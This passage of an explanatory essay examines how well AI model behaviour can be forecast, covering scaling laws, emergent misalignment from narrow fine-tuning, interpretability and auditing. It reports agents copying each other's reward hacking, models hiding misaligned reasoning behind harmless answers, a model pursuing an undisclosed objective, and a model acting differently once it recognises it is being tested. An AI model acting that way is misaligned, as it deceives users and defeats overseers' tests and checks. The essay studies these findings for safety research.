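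The low figure for cheating is compatible with Gray Swan's results, because a correlation ignores the overall level. If one model cheats ten times as often as another on every task, their rates are perfectly correlated. Together, the two sets of results suggest that how much a model cheats depends largely on the model, while the task largely determines where it cheats. The comparison is rough, because Blandfort and Pawar used short text tasks for cheating and Gray Swan used agents. Similarly, a question's difficulty depends mostly on the question, not the model. When agents have to follow a policy, testers can't tell where a model is likely to break the rules from its average or from other models' records, so they have to try that model on those tasks.

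When the same test is repeated, the changes are mostly in the details of a failure, such as which wrong answer a model gives after long reasoning or which of ten identical runs goes wrong. A forecaster can predict how often such failures occur but not the next one.

How often agents cheat can change suddenly when they see each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models. When agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Among agents who saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still did. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. It may be impossible to predict which agent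 will cheat first, but once one has, it is much easier to predict where cheating will occur next.

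## Can we predict what further training will do to a model?

Testers' findings about a model's failures apply to one set of weights, and developers keep changing the weights. They pre-train larger models and train finished ones further on new examples. One result of this training is regular enough to forecast before paying for the full run, but others have surprised even the people running the experiment.

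### Loss and compute

Loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, is the result that changes regularly with training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". We give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigns to "chocolate". The negative natural logarithm of that probability is 0.69 if the probability is 0.5, and 2.30 if it is 0.1. The loss is the average of this value over every token in a text, and some authors call it log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 1.94 means a perplexity of about 7, so the model is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens at every step.

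In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues reported that loss falls smoothly as developers add weights, data and compute (the arithmetic operations that go into training). Researchers call this regularity a scaling law. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the following version to several hundred training runs:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The constant 1.69 estimates how unpredictable the text itself is, which no model can reduce. The other two terms shrink as the model and its data grow. Compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so a developer with ten times as much compute can multiply both by about 3.16.

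| Compute | Weights | Training tokens | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.937 |
| 10× | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.865 |
| 100× | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.814 |

The first tenfold increase reduces the loss by 0.072 and the next by 0.051. This pattern prediction is unusually precise, giving the average error to three decimal places, but it does not predict which tokens the model will get wrong.

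According to the GPT-4 technical report (2023), OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on the company's own unpublished code from training runs that used the same methods and at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, still recommends loss for such forecasts. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he points out that loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training, but that it doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

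### Why skills are harder to forecast

People mostly want to know what a model will be able to do, which loss doesn't measure directly. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it couldn't have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Arithmetic was a standard example, because scores stayed near zero over a wide range of model sizes and then rose quickly.

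Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, a model gets each one right with probability p, and only a perfect answer counts. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score goes from 0.1% to 2.8% to 35%. Someone who scored each token separately would see steady improvement.

This removes much of the mystery but less of the practical difficulty. Someone worried about a model carrying out a ten-step break-in needs to know whether it can complete all ten steps, so partial credit doesn't help them. To forecast the jump from p, they would need an accurate value of p for small models and some idea of how the steps depend on one another. Multiple-choice tests add a further complication, because a model can become more confident in the right answer and still choose a wrong one in which its confidence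 has grown even more.

Forecasters now often predict a model's test score in two stages. They use training compute to predict how much probability the model will give to the correct answer, then convert that probability into a score. This works best for tests with a fixed list of options. When the task is to write a program, many different answers are correct, and it's not obvious which probability to use. OpenAI still forecast GPT-4's pass rate on some programming problems from the results of much smaller models. The GPT-4 Technical Report also describes a task on which larger models had done steadily worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

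Some of the irregularity comes from differences in what models were trained on. *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) compares models pre-trained on different collections of text. Models scored higher on a test when the word frequencies in their training text more closely matched those in the test, so a test that looks like a distribution shift may be fairly similar to the training data. Developers also differ in how much they train models on tasks like those in tests. When researchers give every model the same training on such tasks before testing, scores follow compute more smoothly, and small models' results become a better guide to those of large ones.

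Reinforcement learning can also improve a model's skills while leaving the loss of the base model (the model as it stands after pre-training) unchanged. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates the size of this effect for open-weight reasoning models, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Among models with the same loss, scores rose 52% as fast over time as the scores of the best open models, with a confidence interval from 35% to 75%. The estimate may not apply to the leading companies' private models. If it does, even someone who knew a future model's loss exactly would be unable to predict about half of the progress from it.

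Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss (quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). The forecast of GPT-4's programming score is a partial exception, but it covered only one kind of task and one planned model.

### The break of 2026

The comment was a response to a rare release of data. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November 2026, reports the loss of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured every model on the same set of its own code, which it keeps out of training. Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wants AI developers to use loss as a shared measure when they agree on safety standards.

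The evaluation group METR fitted two straight lines to these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). Loss falls by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Over the ten months after the break, loss falls by about 0.13 on the new line, compared with about 0.02 on the old one. The ratio depends on how one fits the lines, and METR puts it between four and ten, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on the Swedish news site Techkoll.

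Some of the contrast may come from the measurement. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens, and longer tokens are harder to predict. If the published figures don't correct for this, they understate early progress and make the old line too flat. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the curve's whole shape might be an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase expresses doubt that this explains the break. Anthropic's figures, which use different text, also show loss falling faster in 2026. The change is less distinct there, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

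The break doesn't refute the scaling law, which relates loss to compute while methods stay the same. OpenAI's chart plots loss against the date, and Raschka would like to see it plotted against compute instead. The slope over time depends on how fast a company adds compute and how much it improves its methods. For example, Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes a method that matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the compute. The numbers in Hoffmann's formula, such as 406.4 and 0.34, apply to the methods DeepMind was using in 2022, and better methods change them. If methods had stayed the same and compute had kept growing by the same factor each year, the formula would have predicted a gradual slowdown.

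In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous LessWrong writer gw (2026) offers a mundane explanation for the steep fall in loss. OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for about two years. When it solved those problems, it could use all the research and computing power it had accumulated in the meantime at once. If this is right, the fall should slow once the company has caught up. If instead research itself has become faster, for instance because AI does more of it, the steep fall should continue. The loss of OpenAI's next few models should help to distinguish the two explanations.

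OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from the unusually large GPT-4.5, but models improved enormously, mostly through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four measures of capability around the arrival of reasoning models. The fourth was a programming test that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training had not emphasised.

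Loss showed a break in 2026, but according to Techkoll, neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index shows a matching one. METR researchers suggest that models differ in how well they use a long output, and that gains in this skill can raise test scores even when loss hardly changes. This is still a hypothesis, which they published as an unfinished research note.

An outsider who, in late 2025, extrapolated from four years of OpenAI's data would have had the slope wrong by a factor of about seven. No one can predict from the records of past models which training method will come next. OpenAI itself was in a better position, because a developer can run small pilots with the method it intends to use and extrapolate from them to the full-sized run, as OpenAI had done for GPT-4.

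### A surprise from faulty code

No comparable law exists for how training changes the way a model behaves. The best-known surprise involves fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Companies routinely do this to adapt a model to a particular job.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 short exchanges in which a user asked for code and the reply contained an undisclosed security flaw. Nothing in the data concerned violence or politics. But when the team asked the model questions unrelated to programming, it sometimes suggested violence as a way to make quick money or argued that humanity should be wiped out. Emergent misalignment is this kind of broad bad behaviour that appears after developers train a model further on narrow, flawed data.

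GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions, which the researchers had picked because they produced interesting behaviour. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the rate was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. The original GPT-4o and a version fine-tuned on secure code gave practically no such answers. Another version was trained on the same flawed code, but the users in its training data had asked for insecure code for a security class. That version stayed well behaved, so the flaws alone didn't cause the change, and it mattered whether the reply deceived the user.

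The team found the effect by accident. Before publishing, they gave other researchers a long list of possible results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising, especially the praise for Hitler and the hostility towards humans. They weren't asked for probabilities, so the survey doesn't show how unlikely they thought the results were, but it is still good evidence that experts did not expect them.

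Later experiments produced the effect with more realistic training. The review *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes work by MacDiarmid and colleagues, who let a model learn to cheat on real programming tasks during reinforcement learning and found that it also became misaligned more generally. The rate of cheating stayed near zero for about 50 training steps and then rose sharply, so someone extrapolating from those steps would have predicted no problem. In 40–80% of the misaligned responses, the model's reasoning was misaligned but its final answer looked harmless, so a tester who read only the answers would have missed them.

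### How general is the effect?

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o, where it worked, and on 12 open models with between 4 billion and 671 billion weights. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then had both complete 240 neutral sentences. One began, "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code wrote that it would hunt the person down with a gun.

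They ran everything twice with different random seeds (the numbers that fix the chance elements of training). Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both with more than 200 billion weights, became significantly more misaligned both times. Three other models did so in one run, and seven never did. Across all 13 models, including GPT-4o, the correlation between size and the strength of the effect was 0.67, although GPT-4o's size is an outside estimate. The three mixed results are hard to predict because the model and data were the same in both runs and only the seed differed.

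The models that became misaligned learned most of the skill they were being taught before the misalignment appeared. Each fine-tuning run took about 40 steps. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of what it would learn about writing insecure code by step 8, and showed no significant misalignment until after that. Across the seven runs with misalignment, the models had learned 93% of the skill on average by the last point before significant misalignment appeared, though in one run the figure was only 75%. Schreiber and Goldstein therefore recommend stopping training early.

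Stopping early is a useful remedy, but a developer can't work out the stopping point from an earlier run. The last safe step ranged from 8 to 36, and for Qwen3-235B it was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other. Developers therefore have to test for misalignment throughout the training. "Safe" means only that the tests found no significant difference from the copy trained on secure code, and they could have missed a subtler one.

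Other researchers have found the effect in much smaller models, and differences in training data explain much of the apparent conflict with the result of two in 12. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Chua and colleagues in which Qwen3-32B gave misaligned answers 0% of the time after training on insecure code and about 42% of the time after training on bad medical advice. The result of two in 12 therefore applies to insecure code, which is a rather weak cause of misalignment. Size still matters with medical data, where the correlation in Schreiber and Goldstein's own experiments was even higher, at 0.90.

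Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) note in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the rate also depends on the questions, the model that judges the answers, and the score below which an answer counts as misaligned. Fine-tuning can also make a model less competent, and a judge may mistake its confused answers for malicious ones. To address this, the researchers fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, using 3,202 test items. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained models on the same prompts with good answers, and those models showed almost no misalignment.

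Their main finding is that two models with the same overall rate of misalignment can misbehave in quite different ways. One may mostly deceive people while the other mostly gives dangerous advice. A forecast that "this training will cause 10% misalignment" therefore leaves out much of what a developer needs to know. But they trained each model only once on each dataset. Given how much the random seed mattered in Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, some of the differences between these models may be due to chance.

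### Which questions go wrong

Even a badly affected model answers most questions decently. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that the model before fine-tuning can be used to predict which questions will get bad answers afterwards. They ran the fine-tuning examples and 822 questions from real users through the original model and recorded its activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes on the way to an answer. They averaged the activations for the fine-tuning examples and measured how far each question's activations were from that average. Then they fine-tuned the model and had a second model score its answers for evil from 0 to 100.

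The closer a question was to the training data, the worse the answer tended to be. Over 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between a question's distance from the training data and how evil the answer was came to −0.73. In the original models it was only −0.07, so the nearby questions weren't just ones that always get bad answers. The −0.73 figure makes the method look somewhat better than it is. The researchers averaged scores over groups of up to 20 questions at similar distances, which smooths out differences between individual questions. They also reported the correlation from the network layer where it was strongest, which nobody could have identified before the fine-tuning, although many other layers gave similar results.

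Distance would explain why insecure code is a weak cause of misalignment, since in these models it is further from ordinary questions than bad advice is. Li and colleagues tested this by changing the format of the training data but not its content. When they rewrote bad medical advice as code snippets, for example, the model learned the same false claims but became less misaligned. Averaged over their models and datasets, the code versions caused 52.5% less misalignment than the advice versions.

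They use these results to argue against two popular explanations. The first is that fine-tuning switches the model to an evil persona. A fine-tuned model's answers were worse on nearby questions than on distant ones, but those of a model instructed to be evil were not. The second is that fine-tuning shifts the activations of all misaligned models in the same direction, whatever the data. In the model Olmo, the directions for medical and financial advice were similar (0.77, where 1 means identical), but those for medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). This is strong evidence against a single direction for all data. The evidence against personas is weaker, because a persona acquired through training may not behave like one adopted on request.

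Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also used activations from before the fine-tuning, and got more modest results for individual questions. Their predictions accounted for 20–50% of the variation in how harmless the answers were. They had to fine-tune the model and score its answers to some of the questions before they could predict the scores for the rest. The method can save a tester a lot of work, but a developer can't use it to spot problems before training starts.

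Zhang and colleagues also found that the lower a model's loss on the narrow data, the more misaligned it generally became, which is less encouraging for early stopping. They tried several schedules for how fast the model learns at each stage, and none produced a clearly better-behaved model at the same loss. Schreiber and Goldstein, by contrast, found a gap between learning the task and becoming misaligned. Both results may be correct. A model's score on a task can level off while its loss continues to fall, and Zhang and colleagues tested the schedules on financial advice, which is closer to ordinary questions than code is. Schreiber and Goldstein themselves found misalignment harder to separate from the task when the training data were medical.

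One worrying side result suggests that even good training data can cause misalignment. Zhang and colleagues built two training sets from a public chemistry forum, one from the most upvoted answer to each question and the other from the most downvoted. The downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the upvoted ones caused some too.

### Forecasting the next surprise

Distance, size and data format may explain this effect well, but the effect was already known when all of this work began, and an explanation developed after seeing the results has had every chance to fit them. There have been more surprises since. Researchers have caused misalignment with data that express nothing worse than unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for recorders played out of tune. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code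 and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded every sequence containing a number with bad associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. That model could become misaligned too. It isn't obvious that a theory based on distance would have predicted this, though someone would have to measure how far lists of numbers lie from questions about ethics to find out.

According to Domingues and colleagues, the rival explanations make different predictions, but researchers have tested each one on a different combination of models, data and training methods, so nobody can compare them. Two of the factors, model size and how closely the training data resembles ordinary questions, are easy to test against each other. If size matters most, a very large model trained on insecure code should go wrong more often than a small one trained on bad legal advice. The small model should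 go wrong more often if resemblance to ordinary questions matters most.

A fair test would use models and datasets that nobody has tried together, including some that turn out to be harmless, so that a forecaster who always predicts misbehaviour scores badly. Before any training, the supporters of each explanation would register the rate they predict for each kind of misbehaviour. The experimenters would train every model with several random seeds and compare the accuracy of the forecasts with that of a crude rule, such as assuming that a new dataset will have the same effect as the most similar known one.

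A forecaster who did well on this test might still miss a kind of behaviour that nobody had listed. As in OpenAI's audit of ChatGPT conversations, auditors who haven't seen the forecasts could search the trained models' answers for anything unusual and count how much of it no forecaster had mentioned. Betley and colleagues' survey was a rough version of this check, done before any explanation existed. Nobody seems to have repeated the survey by giving researchers the new explanations and asking them to predict a result they don't already know.

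## Would understanding a network's internals let us predict it?

Nearly all the forecasts so far relied on records of models' past behaviour. Interpretability research looks inside a trained network to see how it produces its answers, and a mechanistic guarantee would have to come from such work. Researchers understand some very small networks well enough to prove things about them. In large networks, they can often find a part that affects some behaviour, but they can't yet show that the rest of the network won't produce the same behaviour without that part.

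### Features, circuits and interventions

Researchers start by recording a network's activations on many texts. A feature is a pattern of activations that goes with something recognisable in the text, such as a place or a programming error. Single units rarely correspond to one such thing, so researchers often train a second, simpler network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the activations from a long list of patterns, only a few of which are active at once. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out a step, such as copying a name from earlier in a text.

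A feature may correlate with a topic without affecting the network's output, so researchers also change activations inside the network and observe the effect. In 2024, Anthropic found a feature in one of its Claude models that was active when a text mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers turned it up, the model brought the bridge into nearly every answer. Another method, activation patching, copies an activation from one run into another to see whether the answer changes. Each experiment tests a prediction about how changing a particular part of the network will change its output.

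Suppose researchers find a feature in a coding agent that becomes active just before the agent edits a test, and that suppressing the feature cuts cheating from 30% of runs to 5%. This is good evidence that the feature contributes to cheating. To guarantee that the agent won't cheat, researchers would also have to show that nothing else in the network can cause cheating once the feature is suppressed, and the remaining 5% shows that something else can. Even if the rate had fallen to zero, the agent might still cheat in situations the tests didn't cover. Networks can also compensate for damage. In 2023, Thomas McGrath and colleagues at DeepMind disabled one layer of a language model and found that a later layer partly made up for the loss.

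An experiment can establish the first claim, which concerns one part of the network, but the second concerns every other part, on every input the agent might meet.

### The case for just running it

Peter Park, whose background is in biology and social science, argued in *The limited upside of interpretability* (2022) that understanding the internals of a very capable network is unlikely to let us predict its behaviour. He thinks such networks resemble ecosystems and brains more than ordinary software. Following Beckage and colleagues, he argues that an agent acting in a complex environment is probably computationally irreducible, meaning that the most efficient way to find out what it will do is to run it in that exact environment. When nobody knows the environment, Park thinks only coarse-grained models built on sound first principles could help. Such models may hold up in new conditions,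 but they predict rather little.

Park's best example comes from evolution. Natural selection favours genes that leave many descendants, but animals evolved a drive to have sex, and contraception lets people satisfy that drive without having children. Biologists worked this out from behaviour. They still know little about which genes produce the drive, and someone who had tried to predict the effects of contraception by reading the genome would have failed. Park also points to the Human Brain Project, which cost $1.6 billion and fell far short of a working model of the brain.

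Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, reaches a similar conclusion from engineering practice. Engineers trust a device when they have a simple theory of how it works and tests that support the theory. Worden imagines a multiplier that looks up its answers in a huge table of unknown origin. If it passes 120 tests, we know only that those 120 entries are right. Worden argues that a neural network is in the same position, because the only theory of it is the list of its billions of weights, and the only way to use that theory is to run the network. Worden adds that even a superintelligence could not find a better theory.

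That last claim is much too strong. A long list of numbers sometimes has a short description, and researchers have to find out whether a given network has one. Worden is also wrong that passing a test shows nothing about other cases. If a few thousand entries drawn at random are all correct, the rule of three shows that errors are rare, even without any theory of the table. Worden's worry is justified when a user goes looking for the wrong entries, because random sampling doesn't protect against that.

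When Park's essay appeared, a commenter called Erik granted that nobody will predict an advanced AI's every act without running it, but argued that fine detail can still support a coarse prediction. For example, someone who found that an unfamiliar chess network searches ahead through possible moves and puts a high value on winning positions could guess, without seeing a game, that it plays well. Another commenter, Beren, who had worked in neuroscience, pointed out that researchers can read and copy a network exactly, which they can't do with a brain, and that they also know its training data and learning rule. Beth noted that it is useful to model people in terms of goals and habits, however complicated their brains are. Park agreed, but replied that we learn people's goals by watching them, and that nobody can read them off a brain.

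Park's argument combines two obstacles that should be treated separately. The first is irreducibility, which, if networks have it, rules out a shortcut to the exact outcome, but developers seldom need to predict the exact outcome. The second is ignorance of the environment, which affects Park's own method just as badly, since nobody can run an agent in an environment they can't describe. Someone who understood the network might still make a conditional prediction, such as "if this agent ever concludes that nobody is watching, it will edit the tests". Partial readings of a network's internals already have some predictive value. In one case, the distance between activations showed which questions a fine-tuned model would answer badly.

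Park also told Erik that running a model is the more efficient way to learn about it, and that safety research should make such experiments less dangerous, as secure laboratories do for work on viruses. Erik objected that this can't replace interpretability when the worry is deception. To learn by experiment whether a model would seize control of a company's servers, testers have to give it what looks like a real chance. The model may recognise a poor imitation, but giving it a real chance is dangerous. Park may still be right that researchers usually learn faster from experiments. An unnamed commenter made what is probably the fairest point, that predictability is a matter of degree. Chemists predict new cases well and ecologists often badly, and nobody can say in advance which science the study of networks will resemble.

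### Proofs about a network that finds the largest number

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) ran the most exact test of whether understanding a network helps to predict it, in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 very small transformers (the kind of network behind language models) to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and give the largest. Each network had about 8,300 weights and a single attention head, the component that sets how much the network draws on each item in the input. On average, the networks were right for 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs.

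The networks had learned a simple method. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copies whatever it attends to. From this a reader can work out which inputs are hardest. If the input is 50, 50, 50, 51, the 51 gets about 3.4 parts of the attention and each 50 gets one. The 51 therefore gets 53% of the total, slightly more than the three 50s together, and the network should correctly output 51. If the factor had been below 3, the network would have been wrong on inputs like this. People want this kind of prediction from interpretability because it identifies a weak spot before anyone has tested it.

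Gross and colleagues then turned this understanding into proofs. Each proof combines a program that calculates a number from a network's weights with a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy. The simplest program runs the network on every input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes a lot of computation. Running only half of the inputs could guarantee an accuracy of no more than 50%. The shorter proofs use knowledge of the mechanism. One treats attention and copying separately and works through only the inputs with at most three different numbers, then uses the results to derive a bound for all the others.

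| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Treat attention and copying separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the simple form of the attention | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder treatment of the remaining errors | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, and its result is less than five percentage points weaker. It uses about as much computation as running four inputs. The saving grows quickly with the size of the problem. By the paper's formula, running every input for ten numbers instead of four would take over 10^25 operations, about as many as outsiders estimate OpenAI used to train GPT-4.

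These proofs establish both claims that a guarantee needs. Wherever the researchers don't understand part of the network, the proof assumes that part does as much damage as it could. The bound therefore already accounts for anything that might override the mechanism. This assumption also makes the bound loose. A proven accuracy of 95.3% allows for nearly 800,000 wrong answers, but the networks gave about 13,000.

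This looseness gets worse as networks grow. Suppose a network has 100 small errors that its mechanism doesn't explain, each of size 1 and equally likely to push the output up or down. Together they will typically shift the output by about 10, because most of them cancel. But a proof has to allow for all 100 pushing the same way, for a total shift of 100. If a shift of 50 would change the network's answer, the proof can't guarantee that answer. With one general-purpose way of bounding such errors, Gross and colleagues could prove an accuracy of only 0.0003%.

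In an interview with Filan (2025), *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Gross named this noise as the biggest obstacle to larger proofs and described attempts to train networks to have less of it. He had at first hoped for proofs about useful models, but the project has since become mainly a way to grade explanations, on the principle that a better explanation yields a shorter proof or a tighter bound. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for this purpose because it rewards both accuracy and simplicity. Such grading is useful because an explanation of a network can sound convincing and still be wrong.

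### Estimating behaviour from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research nonprofit, instead treats the unexplained parts of a network as random until someone finds a reason to think otherwise. In the example above, ARC would put the combined error at about 10, not 100. This gives an estimate rather than a proof, but the estimate can remain useful as the network grows.

*Competing with sampling* sets out the Alignment Research Center's target of estimating a network's average behaviour from its weights at least as accurately as someone could by running it on random inputs with the same amount of computation. The advantage should be greatest for rare events. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three independent things go wrong together, each with a chance of one in a million, so that the chance of catastrophe is one in 10^18. A tester would need about 10^18 runs to see it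 once, but someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each separately with about three million runs in total.

The estimate assumes that the three things go wrong independently. If they all go wrong whenever the model decides to deceive its users, the true chance could be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. ARC accepts that such assumptions can fail. It conjectures that whenever one does, some structure in the network explains the failure, and that a description of this structure would correct the estimate. It doesn't expect people to understand these descriptions, which could be as long as the network itself, so an algorithm would read them instead.

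For networks with random weights, the method now works. Suppose, for example, that a single unit has two inputs, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The unit adds three times the first to four times the second, and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. The total is normally distributed with a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5, and a standard formula gives the average output as 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. Estimating that average by running the unit on 10,000 random inputs would typically give an error of about 0.03. The same approach shows that the output exceeds 25 about once in 3.5 million runs, an event that 10,000 runs would almost certainly miss.

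Later layers are harder because their inputs are no longer independent or normally distributed. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, pass a summary of the distribution from each layer to the next. The summary contains each unit's average and a measure of how each pair of units varies together. For more accuracy, they add similar measures for groups of three or four units. These measures are called cumulants. For a normal distribution, all cumulants beyond the pairs are zero, so the higher ones measure how far the distribution departs from normal. In a wide network with random weights, that departure is small. With n units in each layer and a summary covering groups of up to K units, the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^K.

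Wu and colleagues tested this on networks with 256 units per layer. With two hidden layers (those between input and output), their best methods were around 1,000 times as accurate as sampling for the same number of operations, as measured by squared error. With four hidden layers the advantage was 10 to 100 times, and with eight the most detailed version did worse than sampling. For rare events they compared one version with a sampler that could afford 5,695 runs. The sampler is useless for events much rarer than one in 5,695. The new method estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than that with a typical error under 30%. (It often takes longer in practice, because nobody has yet written an efficient version for real hardware.)

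Networks with random weights have no practical use, though, and their interesting structure comes from training. The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the first step of a proof by induction, and says the second step, extending it to trained networks, is much harder. Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another. The network learned slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training, perhaps because the method works better on random networks than on partly trained ones. According to 4o4 AI's *AlgZoo uninterpreted models with fewer than 1,500 parameters*, the largest trained model that ARC thinks it more or less fully understands has 32 weights.

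There may also be a limit in principle. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient analysis of its code reveals more than running it would. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) concedes that analysing the finished weights of a network scrambled in this way would be hopeless. ARC therefore plans to watch the training and record each piece of structure as it appears. The limit may never matter in practice, because ordinary training doesn't scramble a network on purpose, but it means that complete access to the weights isn't always enough to understand a network. The researcher also admits that ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial case of learned structure.

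Paul Christiano, who returned to run ARC in 2026, writes in *Returning to ARC* that he can predict GPT-5.6 will solve most of a simple set of mathematics problems, but only because people have already run the model. Nobody can derive its success rate from the way it works. He thinks it very likely that an explanation exists for everything a network does, but he gives less than even odds that finding it is not much harder than training the network. He puts the chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. If the approach fails, he thinks there is a good chance of knowing within a year.

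### Three attention heads in three misaligned models

Work on larger models mostly tries to establish the first of the two claims, that some part has some effect. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, for example, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with about three billion weights, on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. All three copies became misaligned on unrelated questions. They tested whether the same parts of the network were responsible in each copy.

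For each copy, the researchers found the direction in its activations that separated bad answers from good ones. They then took the output of one attention head at a time from the fine-tuned copy, put it into the original model, and measured how far this moved the original in the bad direction. They ranked 368 heads by this effect. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. If each top five had been drawn at random, the chance of all three sharing even one head would have been about one in 1,000. The true chance is higher, because some heads are better placed than others to affect the layer where the researchers measured the direction, but coincidence is still an unlikely explanation.

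Next they ran the misaligned copies, replacing the outputs of the top five heads with those of the same heads in the original model. As a control, they did the same with randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

| Training data | Misaligned answers | With the top five heads restored | With random heads restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
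| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The heads clearly contribute to the misalignment, but they don't account for all of it. Between 11% and 23% of the answers were still misaligned after the change, so a developer who disabled these heads could not conclude that the model was safe. Haseeb and Tahir say they haven't found the complete circuit. Their evidence also comes from only nine questions, with 16 answers to each, and all three copies started from the same model and used one random seed. The choice of seed made a large difference in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments on the same effect.

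The result allows a testable prediction. If a fourth copy of the same model is trained on bad legal advice, for example, the same three heads should again rank near the top, and restoring them should reduce the misalignment more than restoring random heads. The study gives no indication of where to look in a different model.

### Searching for a planted flaw

Auditing exercises test whether these tools help investigators who don't know what they are looking for. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue an aim that it would not disclose. The aim was to get high scores from the automated judges used in training, even where those judges scored answers highly for silly reasons, such as including chocolate in recipes of every kind. Four teams then investigated the model without being told any of this. Three found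 the aim. The fourth, which could talk to the model but had no access to its weights or training data, did not.

That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much interpretability contributed to the success, because the three successful teams could also search the training data. The teams also had good reason to think there was something to find. Someone who investigates an ordinary new model and finds nothing after a week can't tell whether the model is honest or the search was poor.

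Developers have begun to use the same tools before they release a model. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its researchers looked for activation patterns linked to the model's awareness that a situation was artificial, and suppressed them. The model then misbehaved more in some of the tests. This is probably interpretability's most useful contribution to forecasting so far, because even a long run of good test results can be worthless if the model recognised the tests. But the experiment involved only one part of the network. The model may recognise tests in some other way, and suppressing a pattern may have other effects.

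### How much to expect

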